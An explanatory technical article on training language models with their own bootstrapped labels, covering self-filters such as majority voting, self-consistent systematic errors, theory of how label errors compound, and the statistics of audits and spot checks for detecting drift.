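# Ground-truth anchors and audits for detecting drift in bootstrapped labels

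## Bootstrapped labels, self-filtering and ground truth

A bootstrapped label is a model's answer that developers use to train the same model or its successor. Developers turn to such labels when they run out of correct answers. They start with problems that have reliable answers, let the model answer slightly harder ones, train it on those answers, and continue towards problems that no person has solved or checked. Wrong answers would also become training data, so developers filter the labels first. The simplest filters use signals from the model itself, such as how often it repeats an answer. These filters work well against errors that vary between attempts, but they miss errors that the model makes every time. Catching those requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer from a source that does not depend on the model in training.

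### How the loop runs

In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) ran the loop on addition, multiplication, string copying and mazes, where a short program can supply the true answer for comparison. Most of their models had 14 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

1. Train a first model on problems with correct labels, up to some difficulty level. A difficulty level is a position on a stated scale of hardness; for addition it is the number of digits.
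2. Raise the level a little and have the current model answer a fresh batch of problems at the new level.
3. Discard the answers that look unreliable.
4. Train the model on the original correct labels together with all the labels gathered so far, drawing half of the examples from the newest batch.
5. Go back to step 2.

A round is one pass through steps 2 to 4. The batch for round *r* consists of pairs (*x*, *M*<sub>*r*−1</sub>(*x*)), where *x* is a problem and *M*<sub>*r*−1</sub>(*x*) is the previous model's output, used in place of the true label.

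The loop can travel a long way. For sums written with the units digit first, the first model trained on two million correct examples of up to 16 digits. Each round then added 50,000 self-labelled sums, one digit longer than the last, and the model reached near-perfect accuracy at 100 digits with no filter at all. Sums in the ordinary order were harder. Starting from 10 digits, accuracy fell apart after a few unfiltered rounds. With a simple filter, the model stayed above 98% up to 70 digits after 60 rounds. (Filters do not always prevent a collapse; some models that trained on their own majority votes in mathematics broke down anyway.)

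Bootstrapping depends on the model getting problems slightly beyond its training right more often than not. Lee and colleagues found that training on its own labels doesn't improve the model when it can't do this, as with multiplication when it has to skip the intermediate steps.

### Why train on a model's own answers

Expert labels for hard problems are scarce, slow to produce and often wrong. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of training methods that need less and less human input, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add that the cost of human evaluation rises as chains of reasoning grow longer. They also say that when problems are near or above expert difficulty, evaluators may need a model's help to find mistakes.

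There was also an encouraging result from 2024. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, asked how much a model loses if it learns only from easy examples and then faces a hard test. They compared three versions of the same model on the hard questions: one that had seen easy examples, one that had seen hard examples, and one that had seen none. Their measure was the share of the supervision gap that easy data recovers:

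(Easy − Unsupervised) / (Hard − Unsupervised)

A value of 100% means that easy examples worked as well as hard ones. With Llama-2-70b, an open model from 2023, and four question sets ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics, the value was usually between 70% and 100%. Sometimes ten easy examples in the prompt were enough. Easy data could be the better choice when hard labels were noisier, as it was on the college questions once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

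The result has limits, most of which Hase and colleagues state themselves. The benefit shrank as the difference in hardness grew. On college questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%. The tests covered only questions with known answers, and those questions may have been in the models' original training data. The experiments also did not test bootstrapping, because the training labels came from people and the model's answers to hard questions were only scored. A bootstrapping loop trains on those answers. A model can do well on average at the next level and still make systematic errors there that the average does not reveal.

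### Three self-filters

Self-filtering means keeping or dropping labels by signals from the model itself. Three signals are common.

Majority voting is the most widely used self-filtering method. Developers usually sample several answers to the same problem from one model and keep the most frequent. Lee and colleagues instead trained five models from different random seeds and kept an answer when at least four of them gave it. When multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit number, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers kept by the vote were right. Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so agreement is a sign that an answer is correct.

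In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) computed the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from eight samples, are identical. The comparison used two Qwen3 models, each with its step-by-step reasoning mode switched on and off, so the weights stayed the same. The probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the 32-billion-parameter model on a standard set of competition mathematics problems, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487, so about half of all pairs of wrong answers matched. Several of the ten differences are individually within the noise, so the evidence is that all ten go the same way. Voting still had some use, since reasoning also made the models right more often, and problems with fewer than half of the samples correct became 2.7 times rarer. The two effects roughly cancelled in overall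 accuracy.

A second filter uses the model's confidence, measured as the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, or to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct. Developers drop answers below a threshold or give them less weight in the vote. Althoubi tried seven such weightings on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of tests, none of the 280 combinations beat a plain majority vote, largely because the weighted and unweighted votes picked the same answer 98.5% of the time. In one model, high answer probability went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when reasoning was on. These results apply to choosing among answers to one problem. Confidence might work better for dropping whole problems, but relying on it unchecked is risky because its relationship to correctness can reverse within the same model.

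The third filter is based on output length. Lee and colleagues noticed that when their models failed on longer problems, the answers were mostly too short because digits or intermediate steps were missing. So they discarded any output that was shorter than the longest in its batch by more than a set margin. This crude rule is very effective against that failure, but it doesn't catch an answer that has the right number of digits with one of them wrong.

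### A dropped carry

Suppose a model adds from left to right and carries into a column only if the two digits in the next column to the right add up to 10 or more. It gets a sum wrong only when a column's digits add up to 9 and that column should also receive a carry. In 147 + 255, for example, the units add up to 12, so the tens become 4 + 5 + 1 = 10 and the hundreds should receive a carry, which makes 402. The model only checks 4 + 5 = 9, so it carries nothing into the hundreds and writes 302.

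We now sample 16 answers each to this sum and to 147 + 293. The rule works for the second sum, but the model happens to make a mistake in three of its attempts.

| Sum | Correct answer | The 16 samples | Label after the vote | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 440 | 13 × 440, 3 × something else | 440 (right) | 13 of 16 |
| 147 + 255 | 402 | 16 × 302 | 302 (wrong) | 16 of 16 |

The vote removes the three slips but passes 302, which has full agreement. The length filter also passes 302, because it has three digits like the right answer. Filtering by confidence doesn't help if the model assigns a high probability to the answer it always gives. Raising the vote threshold to 14 out of 16 would make the labels worse, because it would throw away the correct label and keep the wrong one.

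Longer sums are more likely to be wrong because each extra column is another chance for the rule to fail. With random digits, the rule gives the wrong answer for about 9% of three-digit sums, 35% of ten-digit sums and 60% of twenty-digit sums. Label accuracy, the share of bootstrapped labels that match the ground truth, would therefore fall from 91% to 40%, while agreement on the wrong sums would stay at 16 out of 16. Drift is a growing gap like this between the labels and the ground truth, over rounds or difficulty levels.

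The example simplifies a real failure. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) found that three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters look one digit ahead when they add, and fail where the next column sums to 9. The paper's account predicts 97.4% accuracy on the first digit of a three-digit sum, and one of the models, Gemma-7B, scored 97.1%. But in that account the model guesses in the doubtful cases and is wrong half the time, so repeated samples might differ and a vote could use those differences. The fixed rule above is harder to detect this way because it gives the same answer every time.

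### Scattered, systematic and self-consistent errors

The three slips on 147 + 293 are scattered errors, which follow no rule and would probably fall elsewhere on another try. The dropped carry is a systematic error, which follows a rule and so recurs across problems of the same kind. It is also a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats when the same question is resampled. The last two terms often apply together, but self-consistency concerns only repeated answers to a single question.

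Errors can occur in a predictable place with no obvious pattern in their values. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) found a condition in which a model always got the first three digits of a sum right and the fourth wrong, but the wrong digit looked haphazard.

Models make both random and systematic errors in long additions. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked leading models from 2025 to add pairs of numbers with up to 100 digits and give only the answer. Many of the mistakes were failed carries where a column added up to exactly 9 or 10, and these looked largely random and independent. If a model fails independently at each of *n* such columns with probability *p*, it gets the sum right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Other mistakes came from misaligning the two numbers, often by exactly three places in models that read digits in groups of three,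 which is much closer to a systematic error. The carry errors looked independent between columns of the same sum, but the experiment did not resample each sum many times, so it doesn't show whether a second attempt would fail in the same column.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, give a formal test for self-consistent error. They take the model's most probable answer and 15 further samples. If all 16 mean the same thing and the answer is wrong, the error is self-consistent; any other error is inconsistent. They measured how well common detectors separate each type from correct answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, a detector based on the spread of sampled answers scored 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. A detector based on answer probability scored 0.82 and 0.63. The first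 result is nearly true by definition, since answers that never vary have no spread to measure. The second is more informative, because answer probability could in principle have separated self-consistent errors from correct answers just as well. Self-consistent errors did not become rarer in larger models.

### Anchors, audits and the four outside checks

An anchor is a problem with a trusted answer. Developers can train the model on an anchor or use it to check the model, but training on it makes it a less reliable check. Lee and colleagues kept their original correct examples in the training mix in every round, which helps keep the model accurate on easy problems. But those examples can't show whether labels on harder problems are correct, and even on easy problems a good score may only reflect memorization. Checking the model therefore requires a held-out set of anchors that are never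 used in training.

That separation is easy to break. In a faster version of the loop, the same researchers let the model jump ahead to every length at which it scored above 99% on test sums. They note that practitioners usually wouldn't have such a score. Answers used this way never enter the training data directly, but they determine what does, so the score on them is no longer fully independent.

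An audit compares a sample of labels, or the model that made them, with evidence from outside the loop. A single audit gives an error rate, but detecting drift requires at least two audits, done at different rounds or levels with comparable methods.

Detecting drift is also a different task from correcting it. Someone who audits 100 labels on three-digit sums from the carry model should expect about nine wrong ones, enough to justify stopping the loop or returning to an earlier model. To repair the labels, the auditor has to notice that the wrong sums all contain a column that adds up to 9, and then relabel every such sum, including those outside the sample. That might take an afternoon in arithmetic, but in a batch of wrong chemistry answers it may be impossible to see what the errors have in common. Further rounds of training are unlikely to repair the labels on their own. When Lee and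 colleagues tracked 19-digit sums that their model had mislabelled, its accuracy on them fell as training continued.

Yang and colleagues list independent audits among the things people would still provide as training relies less on human supervision. Four kinds of outside check are available.

- Expert spot checks: people with the relevant knowledge work through a sample of the bootstrapped labels and record how many are wrong.
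- Held-out problems with verifiable answers: the model answers problems that never entered training, and a known solution, a program or a proof checker settles whether it is right.
- Disagreement across difficulty: auditors compare the model's answers with those of other models or graders, level by level, and look for the point where they part.
- Audits of internal representations: researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether an answer is true, and compare its verdict with the label.

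## Theory of how label errors compound or cancel

The carry model kept the same faulty rule throughout. In a real loop the model also trains on its wrong labels, so one round's errors can produce more errors in the next. The simplest description of this is a recursion:

*e*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *a* · *e*<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*

Here *e*<sub>*t*</sub> is the share of wrong labels in round *t*. The factor *a* is the number of wrong labels that each current wrong label leads to in the next round. The term *b* is the share of labels that would be wrong in the next round even if the current labels were perfect, for example because the problems have become harder.

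Suppose *a* and *b* stay constant. If *a* is below 1, each round corrects some of the errors it inherits, and the error rate settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 1, the rate grows by *b* every round, and if *a* is above 1, it grows exponentially. The table starts from 1% wrong labels and adds half a percentage point of new errors per round.

| *a* | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
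| 0.8 | 1.3% | 2.0% | 2.3% | 2.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.5% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 11.0% |
| 1.2 | 1.7% | 6.2% | 19.2% | over 100% |

An error rate can't exceed 100%, so the recursion no longer applies at the last entry. After one round the three cases have nearly the same error rate, and a check of a few hundred labels can't distinguish 1.3% from 1.7%. If auditors knew the exact rates in three consecutive rounds, they could solve for *a* as (*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>)/(*e*<sub>1</sub> − *e*<sub>0</sub>). But real audits have sampling error, and *a* can change from one difficulty level to the next.

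### Bounds from gradual domain adaptation

The formal results come from research on gradual domain adaptation, where a classifier has correct labels for one kind of data and must adapt as the data slowly change. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to identify the gender of high-school seniors in photographs taken between 1905 and 1935. It was right on 98% of other photographs from those years but only 75% of those from 1969 to 1973. Training it on its own labels for the later photographs raised its accuracy on them to 77%. Accuracy rose to 84% when the classifier instead labeled and learned from the 14,000 photographs in between in order of date, much as a bootstrapping loop moves through levels of difficulty.

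Their main theorem limits how much worse one such step can make a linear classifier:

new loss ≤ [2 / (1 − *d*/*m*)] · old loss + best achievable loss + sampling term

The loss is a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes wrong answers and right answers that are too close to the decision boundary. *d* is the furthest that any example moves between steps, and *m* is the margin the classifier is trained to keep between the examples and its boundary. As long as *d* is smaller than *m*, most examples stay on the correct side, so most of the new labels are right. The fraction in front of the old loss corresponds to *a*. It is 4 when examples move by half the margin and never below 2, so the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps.

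Kumar and colleagues constructed sequences of data on which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches 0.5, even with unlimited unlabelled examples. A better guarantee therefore needs further assumptions about the data or a different algorithm, not just a better proof.

The same paper covers the other two regimes. If the data don't change between steps, the loss after *T* steps is at most *T* + 1 times the original, so it grows at most linearly. Without retraining, the loss would have stayed the same. In the best case, the two classes form round Gaussian clouds that move slowly compared with the distance between them. A classifier that starts close enough to the best one then recovers it at every step, given unlimited unlabelled data and training that finds the right minimum. Inherited error disappears because the correct boundary can be located from the gap between the clouds. Right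 and wrong answers to hard chemistry questions may not be separated by such a gap.

*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2022) proves a bound in which each step adds to the error instead of multiplying it, so *a* = 1 in the recursion. With *n* unlabelled examples per step and an average distance Δ between consecutive steps, the final error is at most the starting error plus terms of order *T*Δ + *T*/√*n* and a further term that shrinks as data accumulate. *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) presents the same analysis and uses it to guide the choice of intermediate steps.

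The linear bound is compatible with the exponential example because the two measure movement differently. Kumar and colleagues limit only how far any single example may move, while Wang and colleagues add up the average movement along the whole path. If more and more examples move, the path gets longer and the linear bound gets looser. Kumar and colleagues also use hard labels (yes or no), whereas the formal setup of Wang and colleagues trains each classifier to match the previous one's numerical output. Kumar and colleagues point out that with soft labels, which are probabilities, the old classifier may already fit perfectly, so training need not change it. The new classifier then keeps the old one's errors without adding any of its own.

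Wang and colleagues found that, with fixed starting and end points, error first fell and then rose as they added steps, because big jumps produce bad labels and many small ones accumulate sampling error. Kumar and colleagues showed that gradually changing the mix of examples isn't enough. When they turned images of handwritten digits a few degrees further at each step, up to 60 degrees, the classifier ended at 88% accuracy. When each step instead swapped in a few more images already turned by 55 to 60 degrees, it ended at 33.5%, about the same as training on the final images directly. By analogy, a loop that adds a small share of very hard problems each round may not be gradual in the sense the theory requires.

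These theorems cover classifiers with two possible answers and data with a measurable distance between examples. There is no established distance between undergraduate and research chemistry, so for a language model *a* and *b* have to be measured.

### Labels composed from simpler answers

When the model builds a hard answer from easier ones, there is a bound that doesn't need such a distance. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, study loops in which the model solves the components of a problem, a fixed rule combines the answers into a label, and the model trains on that label to solve the whole problem directly. For example, the model can add two long numbers by adding them in blocks and joining the results.

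Such a label can be wrong either because the model gets a component wrong or because the rule fails even though every component is right. For example, splitting 1160 + 2245 into two-digit blocks gives 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105. Both sums are correct, but joining them gives 33105 instead of 3405, because the rule doesn't carry the 1 into the left block.

Take the labels that survive whatever filter is in use. Let *C* be the share with at least one wrong component answer, *R* the share that would be wrong even with correct components, and *L* the share that is actually wrong. If all the components are right, the label is the one the rule gives for correct inputs, so it can only be wrong if the rule fails. Every wrong label therefore falls under *C* or *R*, which gives

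*L* ≤ *C* + *R*

The argument holds whether or not component errors are independent. *C* is at most the sum of the component error rates, but it can be much lower when errors coincide. Shin and colleagues give the example of ten components that are each right 90% of the time. If all ten fail on the same 10% of problems, 90% of the labels are right. If each fails on a separate tenth of the problems, every label is wrong. Independent errors would leave about 35% of the labels right.

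A better model lowers *C* but does not change *R*, so *L* equals *R* once the components are perfect. Removing *R* requires a better rule or a filter that rejects problems on which the rule fails.

Retraining on these labels can make things worse again, by at most a factor of two plus two smaller terms:

1. A perfect model would disagree with the labels only where they are wrong, which is on a share *L* of the problems.
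2. Training looks for the model that disagrees least. The retrained model therefore disagrees on at most *L*, plus a sampling term for the finite number of labels and an optimization term for training that stops short of the best fit.
3. Wherever the retrained model is wrong, either the label is wrong too or the model disagrees with a correct label. The first happens on at most *L* of the problems, and the second on at most the share from step 2.

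Adding these up gives

new error ≤ 2*L* + sampling term + optimization term

The proof assumes that a perfect model is among those that training could find. To reach the factor of two, the retrained model would have to reproduce every wrong label and disagree with an equal number of right ones. A model that reproduces its labels exactly has an error rate of *L*, so a model can be more accurate than its labels only by disagreeing with some of them.

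### The worst case over several rounds

Suppose that each problem has two components, that the combining rule is perfect and that the sampling and optimization terms are zero. If the model gets a share *e* of the components wrong, at most 2*e* of the labels are wrong, and the retrained model is wrong on at most 4*e*. The theorem of Shin and colleagues covers a single round, so applying it repeatedly also requires assuming that the next round's components resemble the problems the model has just trained on. The bound then quadruples every round, and for an initial error rate of 0.1% it passes 100% after five rounds. The other columns change the assumptions about overlap and retraining.

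| Round | Errors never coincide, retraining doubles them | Errors never coincide, model copies its labels | Errors always coincide, model copies its labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 1.6% | 0.1% |
| 5 | over 100% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The first column is a limit on what could happen. Reaching it would require the two components to fail on entirely separate problems in every round, and every retrained model to reject as many right labels as it accepted wrong ones. There is no reason to expect both conditions to hold in every round. In a maze task where the components started with 0.6% errors, Shin and colleagues found that 4.7% of labels were wrong on the largest mazes, which entered in the twelfth round.

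The bound can't serve as a safety guarantee either, because the sampling term is far from zero for a neural network. This term depends on the number of models that training could produce. If each parameter of a 14-million-parameter network can take 2<sup>16</sup> values, the term drops below 100% only with more than 300 million labels. The paper's networks of that size trained on a few hundred thousand labels per round. In practice, such networks generalize from much less data than the formula requires.

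The theorem also bounds error only on problems that pass the filter. Suppose the rule finds the longest run of repeated symbols in a string by taking the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves. This rule never produces a run longer than those it started with, and if the filter removes strings where a run crosses the middle, longer runs get no labels. Shin and colleagues prove that if such answers make up 0.1% of the accepted labels, a model that never gives them loses only 0.1 percentage points in average accuracy.

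### Shrinkage and misdirection

So far, every wrong label has counted the same. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that this leaves out the most important factor, whether different errors push the model in the same direction. They study reinforcement learning, in which the model samples several answers to each problem and becomes more likely to give the ones that earn a reward. The reward usually goes to answers that match a reference, which they call gold, but in the self-labelled version it goes to answers that match the majority vote.

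Each problem has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make its rewarded answers more probable. Training adds up the gradients for a whole batch of problems and changes the parameters once. The vote and the reference give different gradients only on problems where the majority is wrong. Wilson and colleagues split the effect of those problems into two parts:

*G*<sub>vote</sub> = (1 − *β*) · *G*<sub>gold</sub> + *E*<sub>⊥</sub>

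*G*<sub>gold</sub> and *G*<sub>vote</sub> are the batch updates computed from the gold labels and from the vote. The shrinkage *β* is the fraction of the correct update that is missing from *G*<sub>vote</sub>. It slows learning, much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection *E*<sub>⊥</sub> is the part of *G*<sub>vote</sub> at right angles to the correct update, and it moves the model somewhere the correct update would not.

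Their Proposition 2 gives the size of the misdirection relative to the correct update, *M* = |*E*<sub>⊥</sub>| / |*G*<sub>gold</sub>|, for a batch of *B* problems:

*M*² = *w* · (*s*<sub>err</sub>/*s*<sub>gold</sub>)² · [1 + (*wB* − 1)*κ*<sub>err</sub>] / [1 + (*B* − 1)*κ*<sub>gold</sub>]

- *w* is the share of problems with a wrong majority.
- *s*<sub>err</sub> and *s*<sub>gold</sub> are the typical sizes of one problem's misdirected error and of one problem's correct gradient.
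- *κ*<sub>err</sub> is the error coherence, roughly the average cosine between the errors of two different problems. It is 0 if they point in unrelated directions and 1 if they all point the same way. *κ*<sub>gold</sub> is the same measure for the correct gradients.

The formula follows from how arrows add up. A hundred arrows of length 1 in unrelated directions have a sum of length about 10, and a hundred that point the same way have a sum of length 100. Correct gradients share a direction, since much of what helps on one problem helps on others. If the errors share none, the correct part outgrows them as the batch gets larger, and *M* shrinks to zero however many labels are wrong. If the errors do share a direction, both grow at the same rate, and *M* approaches a floor that no batch size removes:

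*w* · (*s*<sub>err</sub>/*s*<sub>gold</sub>) · √(*κ*<sub>err</sub>/*κ*<sub>gold</sub>)

Suppose 30% of the majorities are wrong, errors and correct gradients are equally large, and *κ*<sub>gold</sub> is 0.02. If the errors are incoherent, *M* falls from 0.22 for 256 problems to 0.06 for 4,096. If they are as coherent as the correct gradients, *M* falls only from 0.35 to 0.30.

When errors are coherent, their rate matters as well as their coherence, because the floor is proportional to *w*. Wilson and colleagues' summary of their result, "Error coherence, not error rate", is therefore right only for incoherent errors.

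### Measurements on five models

To test this, Wilson and colleagues sampled answers to thousands of mathematics problems from five open Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and recorded the gradient of every answer. They could then calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same answers.

Even correct updates vary with the choice of problems. Two gold updates from separate halves of the problems had a cosine between 0.37 and 0.84, depending on the model. That level of agreement is the fair baseline for a vote update, which matched a gold update nearly as well as another gold update did. After correction for the noise from sampling problems, the cosine between vote and gold updates was 1 within the margin of error on all five models.

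The errors were also incoherent enough for the theory to apply. On one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average alignment between correct gradients was 0.022 on problems where the majority was right and 0.0066 where it was wrong. The average alignment between error gradients was at most 0.0004, about the same as for a random reward. At ordinary batch sizes, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output, so the change came mostly from other problems. In the first training batch, the vote update still raised the expected correct reward on 82% of the problems where the majority was wrong.

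The clearest evidence comes from a controlled comparison on the 1.7-billion-parameter model. Wilson and colleagues started from accurate right-or-wrong marks for each sampled answer, then flipped some of them at random in one version and about the same share by a single rule in the other. The rule marked the longest correct answers as wrong and the shortest incorrect answers as right.

| Share of marks flipped | Corrected cosine with gold, random flips | Corrected cosine with gold, shared rule |
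|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values above 1 are due to sampling error, and the 30% random figure was too noisy for a confidence interval. Random flips don't change the direction of the expected update. If each mark flips independently with probability *p* below one half, the expected update is exactly (1 − 2*p*) times the correct one, so 30% flips shrink it by 60%. When the same share of flips follows the shared rule, the update turns slightly away from the correct direction. Both sets of marks have the same accuracy, so accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

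The damage depends on the size of the errors and how much they cancel the correct update, as well as on their coherence. An off-the-shelf reward model, a network trained to score answers, made slightly more coherent errors than the shared rule, but its corrected cosine was still 0.98.

### Where the cancellation stops

These results apply to single updates, and updates that were equal in expectation still produced different models. Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with each reward on the same problems in the same order. After 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority answers on held-out competition problems had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. In an earlier comparison at step 10, doubling the batch didn't close the gap, so random errors in the direction of individual updates probably aren't the cause.

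Part of the explanation may be that errors accumulate between steps. The distance between the two training runs grows with the square root of the number of steps if the errors of successive updates are unrelated, and in proportion to the number of steps if they share a direction. Over nine steps, the average cosine between the errors of different updates was 0.03, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.40 for gold. The total error grew slightly but detectably faster than it would have if the errors were unrelated, and a bootstrapping loop can run for far more than nine steps.

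The age of the labels also matters, because old labels can be almost as accurate as fresh ones but deliver much less of the correct update. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabelled the current model's answers with the majority votes of the original model. These old votes were right on 33% of problems and fresh votes on 35%, but the old votes delivered only 63% of the correct update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

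However, voting did repair some errors. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 difficult held-out problems, and after 20 steps the majority was right on 13 of them. It changed from right to wrong on only 3 of the 68 problems that the original majority had answered correctly. So voting can reduce errors without outside answers, which is how *a* might stay below 1.

The results don't directly apply to a loop that trains on its labels as plain examples, as Lee and colleagues' experiments do. In the reinforcement learning that Wilson and colleagues study, a problem affects the update only if its sampled answers earn different rewards. When a model writes 302 for 147 + 255 in all 16 samples, the vote gives every sample the same reward, so the problem doesn't affect the update. A loop that uses plain examples would train on 302 as if it were correct.

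A related limit is that the main comparison leaves out problems on which the samples were all right or all wrong, because the correct update for those problems is zero. This excluded 92 of 256 problems for the 4-billion-parameter model. Adding them back left the expected direction about the same but increased the misdirection in that batch from 0.43 to 0.75 of the correct update.

All the models worked on mathematics, and only one went through full training runs. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to fail when errors recur across many problems, as with widespread misconceptions.

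### What an audit has to record

An audit therefore has to record what the errors have in common as well as how many there are. With the carry model, every wrong three-digit sum has a tens or hundreds column that adds up to 9, but only about 11% of the right ones do. Scattered errors could produce the same error rate without this pattern.

For each wrong label, the record should include the wrong and correct answers, the round, the difficulty level, the kind of problem, and whether the model gives the same answer when resampled. If the label was built from components, the record should also show whether a component or the combining rule failed. Auditors need the same details for a sample of correct labels, since a feature of the errors is informative only if it is rarer among correct labels.

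If the wrong labels share no visible feature, auditors with access to the model's parameters could measure coherence directly by computing how each wrong label changes the gradient and averaging the alignment of these changes over all pairs. This needs correct answers only for the audited problems, and 76 wrong labels give 2,850 pairs. An average well above that of a random reward would be a reason to look for a shared cause even when the error rate is low.

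## Statistics of spot checks and held-out problems

An auditor who checks a sample of labels and finds no errors can put an upper limit on the error rate of the whole batch. Suppose a share *p* of the labels is wrong. A label picked at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* independent picks are all right with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If this is 5% or less, a clean sample rules out an error rate of *p* or more with 95% confidence. Solving for *n* gives

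*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| Error rate to rule out | Checks needed if none is wrong | Checks needed if one is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Solved for the error rate, the formula gives an upper limit of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup> after *n* clean checks, so ten clean checks still allow an error rate of almost 26%. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive the same limit for small clinical trials in which no patient has a bad reaction, and warn against concluding from such a trial that a treatment is harmless.

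The rule assumes that the checkers are always right, though even experts make mistakes, and that the auditor fixes the number of checks in advance. If 5% of the labels are wrong, about one in twenty batches of 59 labels will still contain no errors. Someone who keeps drawing new batches until one has no errors has a 39% chance of finding one within ten tries.

Good labels can also fail the test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, a sample of 299 has no errors only 22% of the time, so most audits of that size couldn't show that the rate is below 1%. Hampton, MacKenzie and Forsyth (2019), in *How many to sample?*, calculated how many checks are needed when some errors are likely. They studied animal welfare audits, which count injuries and deaths, but the calculation is the same for labels. At a true rate of 5%, it takes 312 checks to bring the expected 95% upper limit down to 7.5%. By the same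 formula, a true rate of 1% and a limit of 1.5% need about 1,630. In one record they examined, 167 of 9,540 sheep shipped by sea died (1.8%), which was only just enough evidence that the death rate was below the 2% standard.

The usual margin of error, 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate *e*, is unsuitable for small samples. The standard error is √(*e*(1 − *e*)/*n*), so a sample with no errors gives a margin of zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with known true accuracy. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the truth 92.5% of the time, and the share was lower for smaller samples. They recommend the Wilson interval, which works even when the observed rate is near zero, or a simple Bayesian one. For 59 clean checks, both give an upper limit of about 6%. This is slightly above the 5% in the table because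 these intervals also allow for error at the lower end.

### Detecting a rise between rounds

To detect drift, auditors have to compare two error rates, *e*<sub>1</sub> and *e*<sub>2</sub>. With *n* checks in each round, the standard error of the difference is

√([*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) + *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>)] / *n*)

By convention, a difference counts as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens by chance 5% of the time when nothing has changed. Auditors also want a good chance of noticing a real change, and this chance is the power of the test. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Setting the difference equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for *n* gives

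*n* ≈ 2.8² · [*e*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>1</sub>) + *e*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *e*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*e*<sub>2</sub> − *e*<sub>1</sub>)²

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 430 checks in each round. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,310, because the difference is one-fifth as large.

By the same formula, it would take about 14,500 checks of each loop to distinguish the recursion's values after one round, 1.3% (*a* = 0.8) and 1.7% (*a* = 1.2). After five rounds the gap is wider and about 350 checks are enough, but by then the loop with *a* = 1.2 has trained on several batches of worse labels.

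Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms. If nothing changes and an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 20. Detecting a change from 5% to 10% then requires more checks, about 820 per round. *evalci* (2026) provides a software library that applies corrections of this kind to comparisons between models. In one public ranking, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were no longer statistically significant after correction.

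Held-out problems can detect a change in error rate with a smaller sample because both versions of the model can answer the same ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a sample-size formula for such paired comparisons. Suppose the error rate rises from 5% to 10% because the new model gets 6% of the problems newly wrong and 1% newly right. The other 93% don't change, so they add no noise to the comparison, and about 210 problems are enough, compared with 430 per round if the rounds used different problems. Spot checks of bootstrapped labels can't be paired this way when every round labels new problems.

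### Related problems

Fifty-nine checks only count as 59 if the labels are independent. Many sets of problems contain variants of the same template, and a model that gets one variant wrong will often get the others wrong too. If each source supplies *V* problems, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

1 + (*V* − 1)*ρ*

Here *ρ* is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between sources. It is 0 if problems from the same source are no more alike than any others, and 1 if the model gets each source entirely right or entirely wrong.

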